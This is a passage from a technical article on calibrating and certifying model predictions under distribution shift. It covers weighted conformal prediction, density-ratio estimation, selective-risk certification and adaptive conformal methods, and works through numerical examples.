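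For the single band, with 10,000 inputs of each kind and a distance of 0.3, this is 0.045 + 0.006, or about 51 cents per patient, compared with $1.50 for deferring everyone. The first term is what an operator who knew exactly which patients were unfamiliar would pay to defer 30% of patients, so not knowing which ones are unfamiliar adds little to the cost.

Total variation distance can exaggerate the difficulty. If old values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and new ones from 0 to 50, the distance is 0.5 and the bound is 81 cents. But every new patient falls within the old range, and each value is at most twice as common as before, so the error rate can at most double. A refined bound that accounts for this is 12 cents.

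None of this helps with a large language model. With *d* = 1,000 and 10,000 inputs, the second term is already about 3, far above the loss of 0.15 from deferring every input. Modern language models have billions of adjustable numbers, and no known procedure can search all the versions that fit their training data.

### Reweighting the old examples

If the operator knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become, they can reweight the calibration data to match. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) does this for conformal prediction sets, the lists of options described earlier. The method assumes covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the chance of each answer to a given input stays the same.

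Each calibration example has a score for how badly the right answer fitted, such as one minus the probability the model gave it. Ordinary conformal prediction takes roughly the 90th percentile of these scores as a cut-off and includes every option that scores no higher. The weighted version first calculates *w*(*x*), the density of input *x* in the new data divided by its density in the old. For a new input *x*, calibration example *i* gets the weight

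*w*(*x*ᵢ) / (*w*(*x*₁) + … + *w*(*x*ₙ) + *w*(*x*))

The remaining weight, whose numerator is *w*(*x*), goes to an infinite score that stands in for the new input's unknown score. The cut-off is the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 90%.

Suppose complex queries make up 10% of the old traffic and 50% of the new. The ratio *w* is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for complex queries and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for simple ones. The table shows 100 invented calibration examples and the cumulative weights for a complex new query.

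| Score | Simple queries | Complex queries | Cumulative weight, ordinary | Cumulative weight, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 81 | 3 | 83% | 57% |
| 0.70 | 6 | 2 | 91% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4 | 98% | 90.5% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 99% | 95% |

The cut-off rises from 0.70 to 0.90, so the set now includes every option with a probability of at least 0.10 instead of 0.30. If new queries of each kind behave like the old ones, the set would include the right answer for only 73% of the new traffic with the ordinary cut-off, and for 95% with the reweighted one.

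Reweighting makes the calibration set less informative. A common formula for the effective sample size divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 36, so the 100 weighted examples are about as informative as 36 unweighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with a target set coverage of 90%. Under a simulated shift, set coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. This was a favourable case because there were only five input variables and the shift had exactly the form that one of their two estimation methods assumed.

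The guarantee fails if new inputs lie where the old data had none, as with the patient at 55, because the ratio there is infinite. A very large ratio at least produces a cautious result. If the calibration weights add up to 100 and the new input has a ratio of 12, more than 10% of the total weight goes to the infinite score and the set includes every option. But an estimate of the ratio that is too low would remove this protection without warning.

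Covariate shift also excludes some of the changes described earlier. For example, when tumours become rarer, the correct probability for the same slide changes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version for such changes that uses the ratio of class frequencies instead.

### Density ratios for text

To estimate the ratio, Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. The ratio for an input is proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the classifier's probability that the input is new. With text from a new domain, the classifier may give every old example a probability near 0 and every new input a probability near 1. Old examples then have ratios near zero and new inputs have enormous ones, so every set includes every option and the system defers everything. In the wing experiment, one type of classifier sometimes gave probabilities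 of exactly 0 or 1, and they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinite weights. Such a limit keeps the calculation stable, but the weights are then no longer the true ratios.

An operator may know that only one simple feature has changed, such as the share of queries in each language. The ratio then depends on that feature alone and is easy to estimate, as long as queries within each language are the same as before. In the tests by Salem and colleagues, reweighting old examples recovered much less coverage than a few hundred new labels did.

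The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and an operator has just one. Guarantees for a single set often depend on the largest ratio. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the ratio is about 21 in a small region and close to 1 elsewhere. A bound based on the largest ratio effectively divides the size of that calibration set by about 21.

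*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) applies reweighting to selective prediction. Its method certifies that the system will answer at least a required share of the new inputs while keeping selective risk within budget. If it cannot certify both, it issues no certificate.

They proved that knowing only an upper limit on the ratio is not always enough, however much data the operator collects. For example, suppose a model is right on half of all possible questions, with no learnable pattern to which half. The new traffic might consist entirely of questions it gets right or entirely of questions it gets wrong, and the ratio never exceeds 2 in either case. If questions almost never repeat, labelled old questions and unlabelled new ones look the same in both cases, but selective risk is 0% in the first and 100% in the second.

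Certification becomes possible if the weights are known, or if they are constant within groups that the operator defines in advance. In 1,024 synthetic settings, the method certified 583 with known weights and 8 with estimated ones, with no violations. A form of weighted conformal prediction that does not guarantee both requirements clearly violated at least one of them in 40 settings. When Liu and colleagues moved a question-answering system from SQuAD to news articles, their method did not certify the system. A later estimate suggested that the system could not have met the coverage requirement within its risk budget, so more data would not have helped.

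### When a label follows every decision

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change, but they need the right answer after each prediction. Let α be the target rate of misses, where a miss is a set that leaves out the right answer. At step *t*, the method builds its set using an adjustable rate αₜ, then updates it:

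αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and the paper's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the rate by 0.0045 and makes the next set larger. A success raises the rate by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

If the rate falls below 0, the next set includes every option and cannot miss, so the rate goes back up. If it rises above 1, the next set is empty and must miss, so the rate comes back down. The rate therefore stays close to the range from 0 to 1. The rate is also a running total of successes and misses, so the average miss rate after *T* steps must be close to the target. With these settings and a starting rate of 10%, the two differ by at most 181/*T*. The miss rate could be as high as 28% after 1,000 labelled decisions, 11.8% after 10,000 and 10.2% after 100,000.

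This long-run average does not limit how many misses can occur in a given hour. At 5,000 queries a day, about nine hours of very easy queries could raise the rate from 0.10 to nearly 1. If the queries then became much harder, the method could miss more than 220 times in a row, for just over an hour, before its sets included every option. A larger step size would shorten this run of misses but make the sets less stable.

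The method did well where labels came quickly. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict 2020 US election results in about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. Set coverage stayed near 90%, while coverage with a fixed rate fell well below that when the time zone changed. They left open what to do when labels arrive late or in large batches, which is common in deployed systems. *SHIFT-JEV*, for example, allows for a labelled batch after each change in the data rather than a label after each decision.

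### Feedback only on the answers given

Adaptive conformal inference controls misses over all inputs, not selective risk. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method for language models that controls selective risk using only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer the model gives.

Their method keeps a weight for each of many possible thresholds and picks a threshold at random for each query, favouring those with higher weights. One piece of feedback can update the weights of several thresholds. Suppose an answer has a confidence of 0.75, the method picks a threshold of 0.6, and the user marks the answer wrong. Every threshold up to 0.75 would have allowed the same mistake, so the method lowers all their weights. If it had picked 0.8, it would have abstained and learned only that higher thresholds would have abstained too.

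Lee and colleagues state that keeping selective risk strictly within budget is generally impossible in this setting. They instead prove a limit on the excess that shrinks over time, even if an adversary chooses the questions. The limit depends on regret, the difference between the method's total loss and that of the best single threshold in hindsight. If regret after *T* queries were √*T* and the system answered half of them, selective risk could exceed the budget by about 3 percentage points after 10,000 queries and 0.3 after a million. Their proven limit on regret is somewhat larger than √*T*, and the limit on excess risk also rises as coverage falls.

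The method reportedly controlled selective risk while keeping reasonable coverage in tests with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1. The tests used two sets of factual questions, with streams that included distribution shifts and adversarial choices. But the method needs correct feedback on every answer. Many users give none, and someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer may approve a confident mistake.

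Random audits could supply more reliable labels, but slowly. An operator who checked 100 random inputs a week would have 5,200 labels after a year. With the settings above, adaptive conformal inference would then guarantee only that the miss rate on the checked inputs was within 3.5 percentage points of its target.
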